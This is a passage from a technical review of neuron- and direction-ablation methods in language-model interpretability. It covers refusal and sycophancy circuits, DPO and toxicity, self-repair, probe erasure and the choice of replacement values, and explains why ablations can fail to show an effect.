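Liu and colleagues found the second of these patterns while developing Perturbation Probing. They measured refusal with F, the average score of tokens that typically open a refusal minus the average score of tokens that typically open a compliant answer. When they ranked neurons by |Δa_n|, the absolute change in activation between a prompt and its altered copy, ablating the top fifty had less effect than ablating the top ten. They attribute this to some of the additional neurons contributing with the opposite sign.

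The top fifty neurons include the top ten, so the larger ablation removes the same ten plus forty more. Removing those forty must have moved F back toward its starting value. Spare copies can't explain this, because removing more of them never restores a behaviour. Neurons that don't write along the relevant direction can't easily explain it either, since removing them should barely change the effect of removing the first ten. Perhaps the forty neurons on balance opposed the first ten, or perhaps the two groups interact, so that removing the forty has a different effect once the ten are gone. The result could also be noise, since Liu and colleagues report the comparison in one sentence and give no effect sizes.

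Their remedy is a score that includes a sign. F is linear in the final activation of the residual stream, F = d·h + b, where d is the difference between the average output vectors of the two token sets. The vector d therefore plays the part of the concept direction v, and each neuron has a fixed weight c_n = d·w_out,n. The score is

I_n = c_n · Δa_n, with Δa_n = a_n(altered prompt) − a_n(original prompt)

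This is the amount by which neuron n directly changes F between the two runs. It is zero if the neuron's activation doesn't change or if the neuron writes nothing along d.

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sign. They argue that the product selects neurons that push in a consistent direction, so larger ablations have steadily larger effects. But the root mean square in their printed algorithm discards the sign, so the new ranking differs from the old one only in multiplying |Δa_n| by |c_n|. That factor demotes neurons that react without writing along d, which could improve the ranking whether or not signs matter. Testing the role of the sign would require comparing the top fifty neurons by |I_n| with the top fifty of a single sign.

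The root mean square also doesn't show whether a neuron's score changes sign across prompts. A neuron that scores +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half has a root mean square of 2, so it ranks as high as a neuron that scores −2 on every prompt. But its scores average 0, so it has no average effect on F between the two runs.

The published scores do not fit the printed algorithm. All twenty of the highest-ranked neurons in the main model, Qwen3-4B, have negative scores, which a root mean square can't produce. The code may have averaged the signed scores, in which case the neurons that changed F the most all happened to change it in the same direction. It may instead have kept only neurons of one sign, in which case the description omits the step that prevents cancellation.

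A consistent sign would still not guarantee that a group ablation avoids cancellation, because the score measures the wrong quantity for that purpose. Zeroing a neuron on the original prompt removes its contribution c_n·a_n, whereas I_n depends on the difference between two prompts. The two agree when the altered prompt switches the neuron off, since Δa_n is then exactly −a_n. In other cases they can have opposite signs, as with two invented neurons:

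| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| c_n | 1 | 1 |
| Activation on the original prompt | 2 | −1 |
| Activation on the altered prompt | 0 | −3 |
| Score I_n | −2 | −2 |
| Direct effect on F of zeroing the neuron | −2 | +1 |

P and Q have the same score, but zeroing P lowers F and zeroing Q raises it. In a group of one P and two Qs, all three neurons have equal scores, but zeroing them together leaves F unchanged. Q must have a negative activation, which is common in the gated models that Liu and colleagues study.

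They do use c_n·a_n to predict the effect of zeroing. For the fifty highest-ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B, they predicted an average change of −38.5 in the linear form of F and measured −37.9. These neurons therefore do not cancel one another out completely, but the sum alone can't be used to tell how much they cancel. Promoters that total 38.5 would give the same prediction as promoters that total 138.5 and suppressors that total 100.

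The same study contains better evidence that rankings mix signs, in a comparison with other selection methods. One of these ranks neurons by the gradient of F with respect to each activation, which estimates how much F would change if the activation rose slightly. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the top ten neurons on this ranking raised F by 31.6 percent, while ablating the top fifty lowered it by 31.6 percent. The first ten had on balance held F down, and the next forty had held it up by about twice as much. The effect changes sign somewhere between ten and fifty neurons, so a researcher who stopped near that point would have found little or no effect and might have mistaken this for redundancy.

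Liu and colleagues argue that their score avoids this problem. But ablating its top ten neurons raised F by 4.5 percent in the same model and by 3.6 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, while ablating the top fifty lowered it by 29.2 and 33.7 percent. If these increases are real, the score also mixes neurons with opposite signs. However, they are small and reported without margins of error, so they are weaker evidence than the reversal of 31.6 percent.

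### Opposing changes in preference training

Research on toxicity offers evidence from a much larger population of neurons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people preferred, and it can make the model's output less toxic. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* ablated the most toxic neurons and found that DPO does more than switch off the neurons that write toxic content to the residual stream, as an earlier explanation had held. When the researchers projected the neurons' activations onto a toxicity probe, they could attribute only 31.8 percent of the reduction in toxicity to toxic neurons that had become less active. DPO had also added signals that point away from toxicity and made many neurons push toward toxicity more than before, so the overall reduction was the net effect of changes that partly offset each other.

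A later version of the study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), replaced this accounting with activation patching. Patching the toxic neurons alone produced between 2.5 and 24 percent of DPO's drop in toxicity, depending on the model. These figures come from an intervention and the 31.8 percent from a projection, so they measure different quantities. The researchers then sorted the neurons into four groups, each of which contributed to the reduction in every model. How DPO changed a neuron's activation depended on the neuron's orientation relative to the toxicity direction. Patching all four groups together reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did.

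Sign cancellation does not explain why ablating toxic neurons reduces toxicity less than DPO does. If the ablated neurons all push toward toxicity, the effects of removing them can't cancel out. The gap arises because other neurons account for the rest of DPO's reduction, and the effects of the four groups add up. This is closer to the many small contributions described in the previous section, with the reduction spread over most of the MLP neurons.

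The evidence for sign cancellation is the narrower finding that many neurons moved toward toxicity even though the total moved away from it. A researcher who ranked neurons by how much DPO had changed them, regardless of direction, would select both kinds. Reversing all of those changes would then restore less toxicity than reversing only the ones that had reduced it.

The later version also describes a method that edits activations according to how each neuron's weights align with the toxicity direction. It uses no preference training, and it reduced toxicity more than DPO did in every model. Sign cancellation would predict this, because the edit avoids changes that increase toxicity. But a stronger edit could also outperform DPO without any cancellation, so this result alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

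### What a coarse grouping hides

Whether opposing contributions become visible depends on how the researcher divides the model into parts. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measured this in two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. If t is the amount that one part contributes to a change in the output, Shu's interference ratio is

R = (Σ t)² / Σ t²

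R is 0 when the parts cancel exactly, and it equals the number of parts when they all contribute the same amount with the same sign. If the signs are random, R averages 1. In the two invented models, R is 196/14 = 14 for Model R and 100/132, or about 0.76, for Model C. For the four ablated neurons of Model C, R is 0 and the cancellation ratio is undefined.

The built-in comparison with chance is an advantage over the cancellation ratio, which grows with the number of parts even when nothing in the network is organised to cancel. Ten thousand equal contributions with random signs typically have a cancellation ratio above 100. Fewer than a thousand such contributions could produce the median ratio of about 41 that Oskin's measurements imply. A large cancellation ratio therefore shows that opposing contributions exist, but not that training arranged them to oppose each other.

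R can exceed 1 even when some contributions oppose others. For example, sixty contributions of +1 and forty of −1 sum to 20, so R is 400/100 = 4 and the cancellation ratio is 5. Ablating ten promoters and ten suppressors would leave the sum at 20.

Shu's prompts give an attribute, such as a colour, to each of two named people and ask about one of them. The model answers with one of two words, and the behaviour measure is the difference between the two words' scores. Shu adds a small vector representing the relation between the two attributes to the output of an attention block in the middle of the model. The derivative of the behaviour measure along that vector shows how strongly the edit affects the answer.

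Shu first split this derivative by the route the edit takes through the later layers: past all blocks, through attention blocks only, through MLP blocks only, or through both. R was below 1 in both models, so the contributions from these routes partly cancelled. But they cancelled nearly as much for random vectors of the same length, for which R was higher by 0.0315 in Qwen and 0.0479 in Llama.

Shu then split the last MLP layer into two groups of units, using a derivative-based score computed on separate data to select 1,120 of 8,960 units in Qwen and 1,024 of 8,192 in Llama. The edits and the total derivative stayed the same, but the difference in R became more negative, reaching −0.1068 in Qwen and −0.1706 in Llama. Most of the change came from the selected units opposing the other units in the same layer. The four-route split had grouped all these units together, so their opposition did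 not show in the sum.

Merging parts can hide cancellation between them. For example, contributions of +3, −2 and +1 give an R of 4/14, or about 0.29, when counted separately. If the first two share a bin, the bins contribute +1 and +1, and R is 4/2 = 2. The total is 2 in both cases, but the binned contributions seem to reinforce one another.

Merging can also have the opposite effect. In an image classifier that recognises pet breeds, Shu edited the background of 444 photographs and measured what each of the 512 final channels contributed to the change in the predicted breed's score. R averaged 9.26 over all the channels, which indicates strong reinforcement. When Shu merged the channels into two groups by the sign of their weight in the classifier, R averaged 0.91. Channels tended to agree within a group, but the two groups tended to oppose each other. A value of R therefore means little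 unless the researcher also reports the grouping.

Splitting the layer differently always changes R somewhat, so the result for the language models needs a control. Shu repeated the split with random units whose overall strength was within 1 percent of that of the selected units. In Qwen, the selected units deepened the difference in R by 0.0753, 0.0699 more than the random units did, so the deepening is specific to the selected units. However, Shu had searched for units with a particular effect, so this doesn't show that the layer divides naturally into two groups.

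Derivatives only estimate the effect of an intervention, and Shu tested the estimates by intervening. If a group of units opposes an edit, weakening the group's response to the edit should make the edit more effective. Shu reduced the response of selected groups by 10 percent on new name pairs and measured the change in the size of the edit's effect, in thousandths of a unit of token score:

| Group weakened by 10 percent | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
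|---|---|---|
| Two attention heads selected as promoters | −0.132 | −0.179 |
| Two attention heads selected as opponents | +0.036 | +0.153 |
| Selected MLP units | +0.137 | +0.065 |
| Random MLP units of matched strength | about +0.115 | about +0.020 |

Spare copies can't produce these increases, which occur in ordinary language models. The increases are tiny, as expected after weakening the response to a small edit by a tenth. When Shu swapped words in the prompt instead of adding a vector, the opposing heads produced much larger increases of 17.6 in Qwen and 70.4 in Llama. The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the MLP units, at least in Qwen, where random units of matched strength had most of the same effect.

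These results make cancellation a real possibility in any group ablation that selects neurons without regard to sign, but they do not show that it caused any particular null result. They concern how a model responds to a change in its input or activations, and Shu did not switch off whole groups of neurons.

The sign of a unit also depends on what the researcher measures. Shu weakened one group of 384 units in an image transformer and measured two comparisons between bird species in the same run. Weakening the group increased the average effect of a background edit on one comparison and decreased it on the other. A second group showed the reverse pattern. The formula for a neuron's contribution, c_i = v·w_out,i, implies the same for concept directions, because its value changes with v. A probe direction and a difference-of-means direction can be nearly perpendicular, so neurons that all promote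 one may include both promoters and suppressors of the other.

### Cancellation between the paths of one neuron

A single neuron can also have opposing effects on the output, because later layers respond to what it writes. It may raise the output directly while activating a later neuron that lowers it. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measured such effects path by path in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. A path is a chain of neurons, one from each layer, from the input to the output. To compute a path's contribution, they multiplied the derivatives along the chain and accumulated the product as the input changed gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. The contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in the output, and those of all paths through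 one neuron sum to that neuron's contribution. The amount of cancellation among neurons, connections and paths can therefore be compared on one scale.

For any set of parts, E is the sum of the positive contributions and I is the sum of the negative ones. The net contribution is E + I, and the gross contribution, which ignores signs, is E − I. The cancellation ratio is the gross divided by the absolute value of the net. If E = 12 and I = −10, the net is 2, the gross is 22, and the ratio is 11.

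The main test case was a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has 128 connections to the second, and 16,384 paths run from it through the second and third layers to any one output. One such neuron was often active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The positive and negative totals over its paths were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect, but on these images they nearly cancelled. Across 12,400 combinations of neuron, digit and output score, the cancellation ratio was roughly three times as large for paths as for connections, and its distribution was nearly the same in networks trained from three random starting points.

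The threefold increase does not by itself show that training favoured opposing paths. Dividing a sum into finer parts can raise the gross contribution but never lower it, and the net contribution stays the same. Each connection in this network divides into 128 paths. If those paths had equal sizes and random signs, the gross contribution would rise about fourteenfold. The actual figure for random signs would be lower, because many paths run through inactive neurons and contribute nothing, and the rest differ in size.

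An intervention gives stronger evidence that the opposing totals are real. For the same neuron, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues set all of its positive paths to their baseline state, then all of its negative paths, and then all of its paths together. The changes in the output closely matched E, I and the net contribution, respectively. The positive and negative effects could therefore be removed separately, at least in this network.

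They also found opposing paths in an image transformer. For all four image classes they examined, the paths through an attention head in each of two chosen blocks had positive and negative totals of similar size, so their net contribution was small. Neither network processes language, and their algorithm for finding the strongest paths does not yet scale to single neurons in large models. It is still unknown how often such cancellation occurs in a language model's MLP neurons.

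The idea is older and began in work on language. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues note that their measure is mathematically equivalent to the "influence paths" that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2020 to study subject–verb agreement in an earlier type of language model. Lu and colleagues used it to rank paths and trace information, not to measure cancellation. Wang and colleagues described a well-known case in GPT-2 small in 2022, but there the cancellation is between units. Some attention heads copy the correct name to the output, while others suppress the token that the model is about to predict.

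When two units cancel each other, ablating either one alone has a large effect, and only ablating both gives a null result. Ablating a single neuron can give a null result if that neuron's own paths cancel. Oskin's null results for single intersection units could therefore come from cancellation between the paths of each unit, but not from cancellation between units.

The projection onto the concept direction, measured just after the ablated layer, helps distinguish cancellation between neurons from cancellation between one neuron's paths. If the contributions of several neurons in the layer cancel, ablating them together leaves this projection unchanged. If one neuron's paths to the output cancel, ablating it changes the projection, but later layers offset the change before it reaches the output.

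Cancellation between paths can also produce redundancy. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy network that computes d = a + b − ab, where an intermediate neuron computes the product ab. When a and b are both 1, d is 1. Setting a to zero removes its direct contribution of +1, but it also removes the −1 contributed through the product, so d stays at 1. Setting both to zero lowers d to 0. The network is redundant in that either input alone is enough to make d equal 1, and this redundancy arises because the positive and negative paths from a cancel when b is 1.

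The backup neurons of the previous section work the same way. Neuron A adds 10 directly but also keeps neuron B from adding 10, and removing A ends both effects. A null result from ablating a single neuron may therefore reflect both redundancy and path cancellation, whereas Model C has opposing neurons but no spare capacity.

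## Explanations that are neither redundancy nor cancellation

The redundancy and cancellation explanations both assume that the ablation removed whatever the chosen neurons contributed to the projection, that nothing later in the model restored it, and that the behaviour depends on the projection. Many null results may come from experiments in which one of these assumptions is false. The model may read the concept from outside the direction v, later layers may compensate for the ablation, the chosen neurons may never have written along v, or the replacement values may have been close to the original activations. Any of these can leave the behaviour unchanged, whether or not the model has spare neurons or opposing ones.

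### A concept that survives outside the direction

Ablating the direction takes the behaviour measure to 0 in both Model R and Model C, so a model whose behaviour survives the ablation resembles neither. The ablation may have removed only one of several places in the layer where the concept can be read. Researchers often conclude from such a result that the model does not use the concept at that layer, but that follows only if the ablation removed the concept from the layer.

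Jiang (2026) tested this in *Refit the Probe* by training a linear probe on a layer's activations, removing the probe's direction, and training a new probe from scratch on what remained. If the ablation had erased the concept, the new probe would have done worse. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. In a Mamba model, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention, accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after for parity (whether the string so far contains an odd number of 1s). Jiang ran five architectures on three such tasks with four random seeds each, and in 58 of these 60 cases the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On tasks with more than two classes, removing every direction the probe used made no difference.

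Suppose, for example, that a model writes a yes-or-no quantity y to two coordinates, so that h = (y, y), and that the probe reads only the first. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss. If later layers read only the first coordinate, the model fails at the task even though y is still available, but if they read only the second, the model's output stays the same.

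In Jiang's experiments, removing the probe's direction lowered the models' accuracy by close to a third on bracket depth, and by at most 4.9 percent on parity and on a task that combines permutations. Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether a model needs the concept. This holds for small drops, but a large drop still shows that the model was using that particular direction, because removing random directions along which the activations varied about as much barely lowered accuracy.

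The second copy of y is a kind of redundancy, but it differs from the spare neurons of Model R. Those neurons all write along v, so adding up the contributions to s would reveal them. That sum would miss the second copy because it is perpendicular to the probe direction.

This problem affects directions found by the difference of means less. For h = (y, y), the difference of means is (1, 1)/√2, and removing it leaves (0, 0). More generally, when a concept is either present or absent, removing the difference of means gives the activations with the concept the same average as those without it. The best logistic probe on those data then makes the same prediction for every activation. Jiang's result is about probe directions, so it applies less to studies such as that of Arditi and colleagues, who removed a difference of means. Even after that removal, the concept may remain in a form that no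 linear probe can detect.

To remove a concept more thoroughly, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020:

1. Train a probe and remove its direction from the activations.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and remove that direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance, or until a fixed budget of directions runs out.
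4. Remove all the collected directions together while the model runs, and compare the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same dimension.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because removing many directions harms a model whatever they represent. Jiang expressed each loss as a fraction of the intact model's above-chance accuracy. On the parity and permutation tasks, removing the whole subspace caused losses between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces caused losses of at most 0.039. Removing only one direction had seemed to have little effect on these models.

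The same reversal occurred in two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity. Removing a single direction lowered Pythia-160M's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points at any layer, with a standard deviation of 6.4, and had almost no effect on Mamba-130M. When up to 256 directions were removed, Pythia lost 0.71 of its accuracy above chance and Mamba lost 0.89, while removing random subspaces caused a loss of less than 0.03.

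Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds because the erasure was incomplete, with only 4 of the 16 runs with pretrained models reaching chance before the budget ran out. The contrast was much weaker on bracket depth, because 256 directions are a third of the stream and removing that many at random already produced a loss of 0.418 in Pythia. Random subspaces may also carry less of the activations' variance than the ones the probes found, which may explain part of the gap. All the models were either tiny or fine-tuned to track a simple state, and none of the tasks resembles refusal or sentiment in a chat model.

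One small model gave a null result that passes these checks. In one of the four Mamba runs on parity, removing only 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the model lost no accuracy. The ablation removed the linearly readable copy of the concept at that layer, and the model performed just as well without it.

Jiang also describes two technical errors that can make a direction ablation remove the wrong thing. The first can arise when researchers rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe, as they often do. Converting the probe's weights back to the original coordinates inflates the weights on coordinates that hardly vary, so the activations may barely vary along the resulting direction. In the pretrained Mamba model on parity, the probe direction carried no more variance than a random direction, so the negligible loss from removing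 it was uninformative. The other error is to train the probe on one vector and edit a different one. For example, a Mamba block returns its output and the earlier stream separately, so a researcher who stores only the stream reads it one block too early.

### Later layers that compensate

A group ablation can also remove a real contribution that later layers then restore. Wang and colleagues (2022) saw this in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads took over when others were switched off. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it systematically in a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport a named player plays, they replaced the output of one layer's attention or MLP block with that block's output on other prompts. They then compared the total effect on the score of the model's preferred token, which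 lets later components change in response, with the direct effect, which keeps every later component's output as it was in the intact run.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was the smaller of the two, although it should be larger because an ablation also deprives later layers of their input. For example, after the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this response the Hydra effect. The late MLP blocks also responded. They normally lower the score of the preferred token, and they lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout cannot be the cause, although Wang and colleagues had suspected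 it.

An attention block that takes over for another is a backup, which makes it a case of redundancy. The MLP blocks respond differently, in that they stop subtracting part of what remains, and no other component supplies what the ablation removed.

McGrath and colleagues separate the two responses with a toy model, y = x + f, where x is the component to be ablated and f is a later component that depends on it. In the table, x is 10 in the intact model and 0 in the ablated one.

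| | f erases x | f replaces x |
|---|---|---|
| f in the intact model | −10 | 0 |
| y in the intact model | 0 | 10 |
| f after the ablation | 0 | 10 |
| y after the ablation | 0 | 10 |
| y after the ablation, with f frozen at its intact value | −10 | 0 |

In both columns, the ablation leaves y unchanged, just as it does when the ablated neurons cancel one another. The left column shows the path cancellation described in the previous section, where the opposing contribution of −10 is already present in the intact model. In the right column, f contributes nothing until x is removed, so a researcher who listed every contribution in the intact model would not find the compensation.

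A researcher can detect both by freezing the later components. This means running the intact model, recording the output of every later attention and MLP block, and then running the ablated model with those blocks' outputs overwritten by the recorded ones. With f frozen, y drops by 10 in either column, which shows that x had a direct effect and that a later response had hidden it. The researcher can then distinguish erasure from replacement by checking the output of f in the intact model. In Model C, however, freezing changes nothing, because the four ablated contributions already sum to zero before any later layer can react.

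Freezing is not very useful when the ablated components act mainly through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of their model had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so freezing every later response would make those layers look irrelevant.

Whole layers are a coarse unit, and facts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. They measured the difference

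self-repair = total change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

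Some of this repair needs no attention head or neuron at all. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP block comes after them. What does come after them is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and all the scores grow. Rushing and Nanda derive

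change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose a token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects.

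The strength of this effect depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text, on 99 percent when it was replaced with its average, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. Measuring behaviour by the difference between two token scores reduces the problem, because the first term then multiplies that difference, which is often much smaller than either score.

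Liu and colleagues found that ablating the refusal neurons in Gemma-2-9B had no effect, however many they removed. They argue that a normalisation step after the MLP block shields the circuit. But rescaling can only enlarge the output that remains after ablation, so this explanation also requires other components that write along the refusal direction.

The studies from 2023 and 2024 do not show how strongly later layers compensate for the removal of a group of MLP neurons, and two sets of measurements from 2026 suggest different answers. When Oskin removed the top contributors to a prediction, the score fell by only about half of their summed contributions, as it would if later components had restored the rest. Liu and colleagues made the same comparison when they tested their predictions for refusal neurons. A ratio of measured to predicted change below 1 would indicate self-repair.

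| Neurons zeroed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.37 |

Almost all the ratios are above 1, so overall the later layers added to the damage. Liu and colleagues present the comparison as a test of whether contributions add up, but it tests equally well for compensation. The fifty Qwen neurons are in the last seven of 36 layers, which leaves few later layers to respond to the ablation. Neurons in the middle layers could behave differently.

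Self-repair explains a weak effect better than an absent one. If later layers restore 70 percent of a loss, a large enough experiment should detect the remaining 30 percent. For self-repair to produce a null result, later layers would have to compensate almost completely on most prompts, or the ablated contribution would have to be so small that the unrepaired part cannot be distinguished from noise.

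### Neurons that respond without writing

Many selection methods look for neurons whose activations change when the concept appears. A neuron selected this way may have output weights nearly perpendicular to v. Liu and colleagues call such a neuron a responder, and they call a neuron that pushes the stream along v a writer. As in Model C, zeroing responders leaves the projection unchanged, but here this happens because each neuron's contribution is close to zero, not because the contributions cancel.

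Liu and colleagues applied Perturbation Probing to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B and zeroed the fifty highest-ranked neurons for each. The behaviour measure fell by 64 percent for refusal and by 80 percent for sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's false premise. Zeroing had no effect on the other six behaviours, which were choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, reasoning step by step, doing arithmetic, calling external tools, and writing code. Stronger interventions on three of these six changed little. Zeroing 200 language neurons produced no Chinese text, zeroing 200 factual neurons changed at most one of 16 answers, and amplifying the arithmetic neurons did not change the model's behaviour.

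They conclude that the neurons in these six circuits are responders, whose activations change a lot but whose output weights along the behaviour direction are negligible. This does not fit well with their own ranking, because their score includes c_n as a factor. A neuron with a negligible c_n could reach the top of the list only if the scores were small for every neuron in the model. That is possible, since the top fifty neurons in a ranking can together account for almost none of the behaviour.

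Their FFN/Skip ratio somewhat supports this reading. It is the amount the last MLP block adds along the behaviour direction, divided by the amount already in the stream when it enters that layer. The ratio was 0.57 for refusal and sycophancy and 0.20 for the choice of language. Across 13 models, it accounted for 81 percent of the variation in how much ablation affected refusal. But 0.20 is not negligible, the ratio covers only one layer, and they list no value for the other five behaviours that ablation did not affect.

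The six null results could also come from a mismatch between a neuron's score and the effect of zeroing it. A neuron that is active on Chinese prompts and inactive on English ones gets a high score, but zeroing it on an English prompt removes nothing. This explanation is unlikely for the language neurons, because Liu and colleagues zeroed up to 200 of them in another model, Qwen2.5-3B, and found no effect on switching from English to Chinese or from Chinese to English.

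Sign cancellation is harder to exclude. The ranking uses absolute values, so the fifty neurons may include promoters and suppressors of similar total strength. The amplification test cannot rule this out, because doubling contributions that sum to zero still gives zero. In SmolLM3-3B, zeroing the code neurons made the model write more code, so the same method had found suppressors there.

Redundancy also remains possible, especially between neurons and attention. Liu and colleagues believe that attention carries these behaviours. If attention already writes enough along the direction to produce them, removing the selected neurons would have no effect, even if those neurons also write strongly along it.

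A researcher can identify responders by computing c_i·a_i for each selected neuron on the prompts used for the ablation and summing the absolute values. If the sum is small compared with the projection, the neurons write very little along v, and ablating them could not have revealed redundancy or cancellation. Zhou's 256 fear neurons would be a good case for this check because Zhou selected them entirely by how they respond.

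The direction itself also needs testing. Instead of removing neurons, Liu and colleagues added a multiple of the behaviour direction to the stream. Adding the language direction made Qwen3-4B switch to Chinese on 99.1 percent of 580 English prompts. That direction can evidently control the behaviour, so it makes sense to ask which components write along it. Adding the directions for arithmetic, facts, code and step-by-step reasoning had no effect. For arithmetic, a direction computed from differences in activations also failed at every layer and strength they tried. If moving the stream along a direction does not change a behaviour, there is no reason to expect the neurons that write along it to matter for that behaviour, and a failed ablation of those neurons does not show how a model distributes a concept.

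### A replacement value that removes too little or too much

An ablation changes the projection by the sum of c_i(r_i − a_i), so it removes almost nothing if each replacement r_i is close to the activation a_i. Suppose a neuron has c = 2 and an activation of 3 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, so it contributes +6 on a harmful request. How much of that an ablation removes depends on the replacement. If the replacement is the neuron's mean activation or its peak (the value it takes most often), that value depends on the texts the researcher uses to compute it.

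| Replacement | Value | Change in the projection on a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests | 1.5 | −3 |
| Mean over harmful requests only | 3 | 0 |
| Peak over mostly harmless requests | 0 | −6 |
| Peak over mostly harmful requests | 3 | 0 |

If a researcher studying refusal replaces a neuron's activation with its mean over the same harmful requests used in the test, they will find no effect, even if that neuron alone causes the refusals. Setting the activation to zero can instead produce a misleading effect. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on every text and adds 2 units of projection onto the concept direction per unit of activation, setting it to zero removes 6 units of projection that had nothing to do with the concept. The model may then fail because its later layers have never received such an input.

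Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, start from this second problem. In their account, an ablation does damage by removing information and also by moving the stream away from its usual values, which adds noise. The noise should be smallest if the replacement is the neuron's value when nothing relevant is present, and they propose the peak as an estimate of that value. When they ablated a randomly chosen half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons (the single numbers that a head computes before its output weights mix them), the model's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 percent with peaks, 49.7 percent with means and 48.0 percent with zeros. With values taken from runs on random text, it fell to between 17.9 and 27.0 percent.

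The advantage of the peak was small and did not hold everywhere. In an image transformer the three fixed values gave similar results, and in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the peak was the worst of the three once 90 percent of the neurons were ablated. Pochinkov and colleagues left out MLP neurons, whose activation functions give them differently shaped distributions. Their criterion, least harm to the model, also suits pruning better than testing necessity, because the value that does the least harm may also remove the least of the concept.

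Whether ablation sets MLP neurons to zero or to their mean activation can be enough to reverse a conclusion about them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared the two methods in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. Reward models score a chat model's responses during its training. They built theirs from six small language models, training them to prefer helpful responses, harmless responses or both, and ablated the 10 percent of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. The table gives the percentage of response pairs in which the models built on SmolLM2-360M preferred the better response. Chance is 50 percent, and the accuracies before ablation come from validation data.

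| Training goal | Intact | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.8 | 57.7 | 71.1 |
| Harmlessness | 72.3 | 49.2 | 22.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 50.9 | 6.7 |

In the helpfulness model, zero ablation lowers accuracy by about 15 points, but mean ablation of the same neurons appears to have no effect. A researcher who ran only mean ablation might attribute the lack of effect to redundancy. In the other two models, mean ablation has the larger effect and makes them prefer the worse response in most cases.

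Each of these figures is an average over three training runs. Tanwar and Atanasova report a larger spread between runs for mean ablation than for zero ablation in 17 of 18 comparisons. The spread reached 42.7 for mean ablation but never exceeded 4.6 for zero ablation, so they used zero ablation for all their other experiments. However, stable results do not make zero the right value. Their selection rule favours neurons with a high average activation, for which zero is furthest from normal. Zeroing a tenth of all neurons, chosen this way, may do so much general damage that many models end up near chance, which would also give stable results. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons did less damage, but those neurons have lower average activations, so zeroing them is a milder intervention.

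A researcher can compute the sum of c_i(r_i − a_i) before running the ablation. If the sum is close to zero because each replacement value r_i is close to the original activation a_i, the ablation is too weak to test anything. If it is close to zero because large terms have opposite signs, the result is sign cancellation. The replacement values may have created that cancellation, since r_i − a_i can have a different sign from −a_i. Repeating the ablation with a second set of replacement values shows whether the conclusion depends on them.

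### Concepts that return only after further training

A model can also relearn a concept if it is trained further after a successful ablation. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label names in text and ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names. They set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining for two passes through the data, it was back at 0.915. The pruned concept had moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had previously responded to similar words.

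The explanations for a null result don't apply here, because the score collapsed as soon as the neurons were pruned. The remaining neurons could not do the task until training changed their weights. Self-repair, by contrast, happens within a single run of the model, without changing the weights. Relearning is therefore not evidence that the pruned neurons had spare copies, though the speed of the recovery suggests that other neurons already carried related information.

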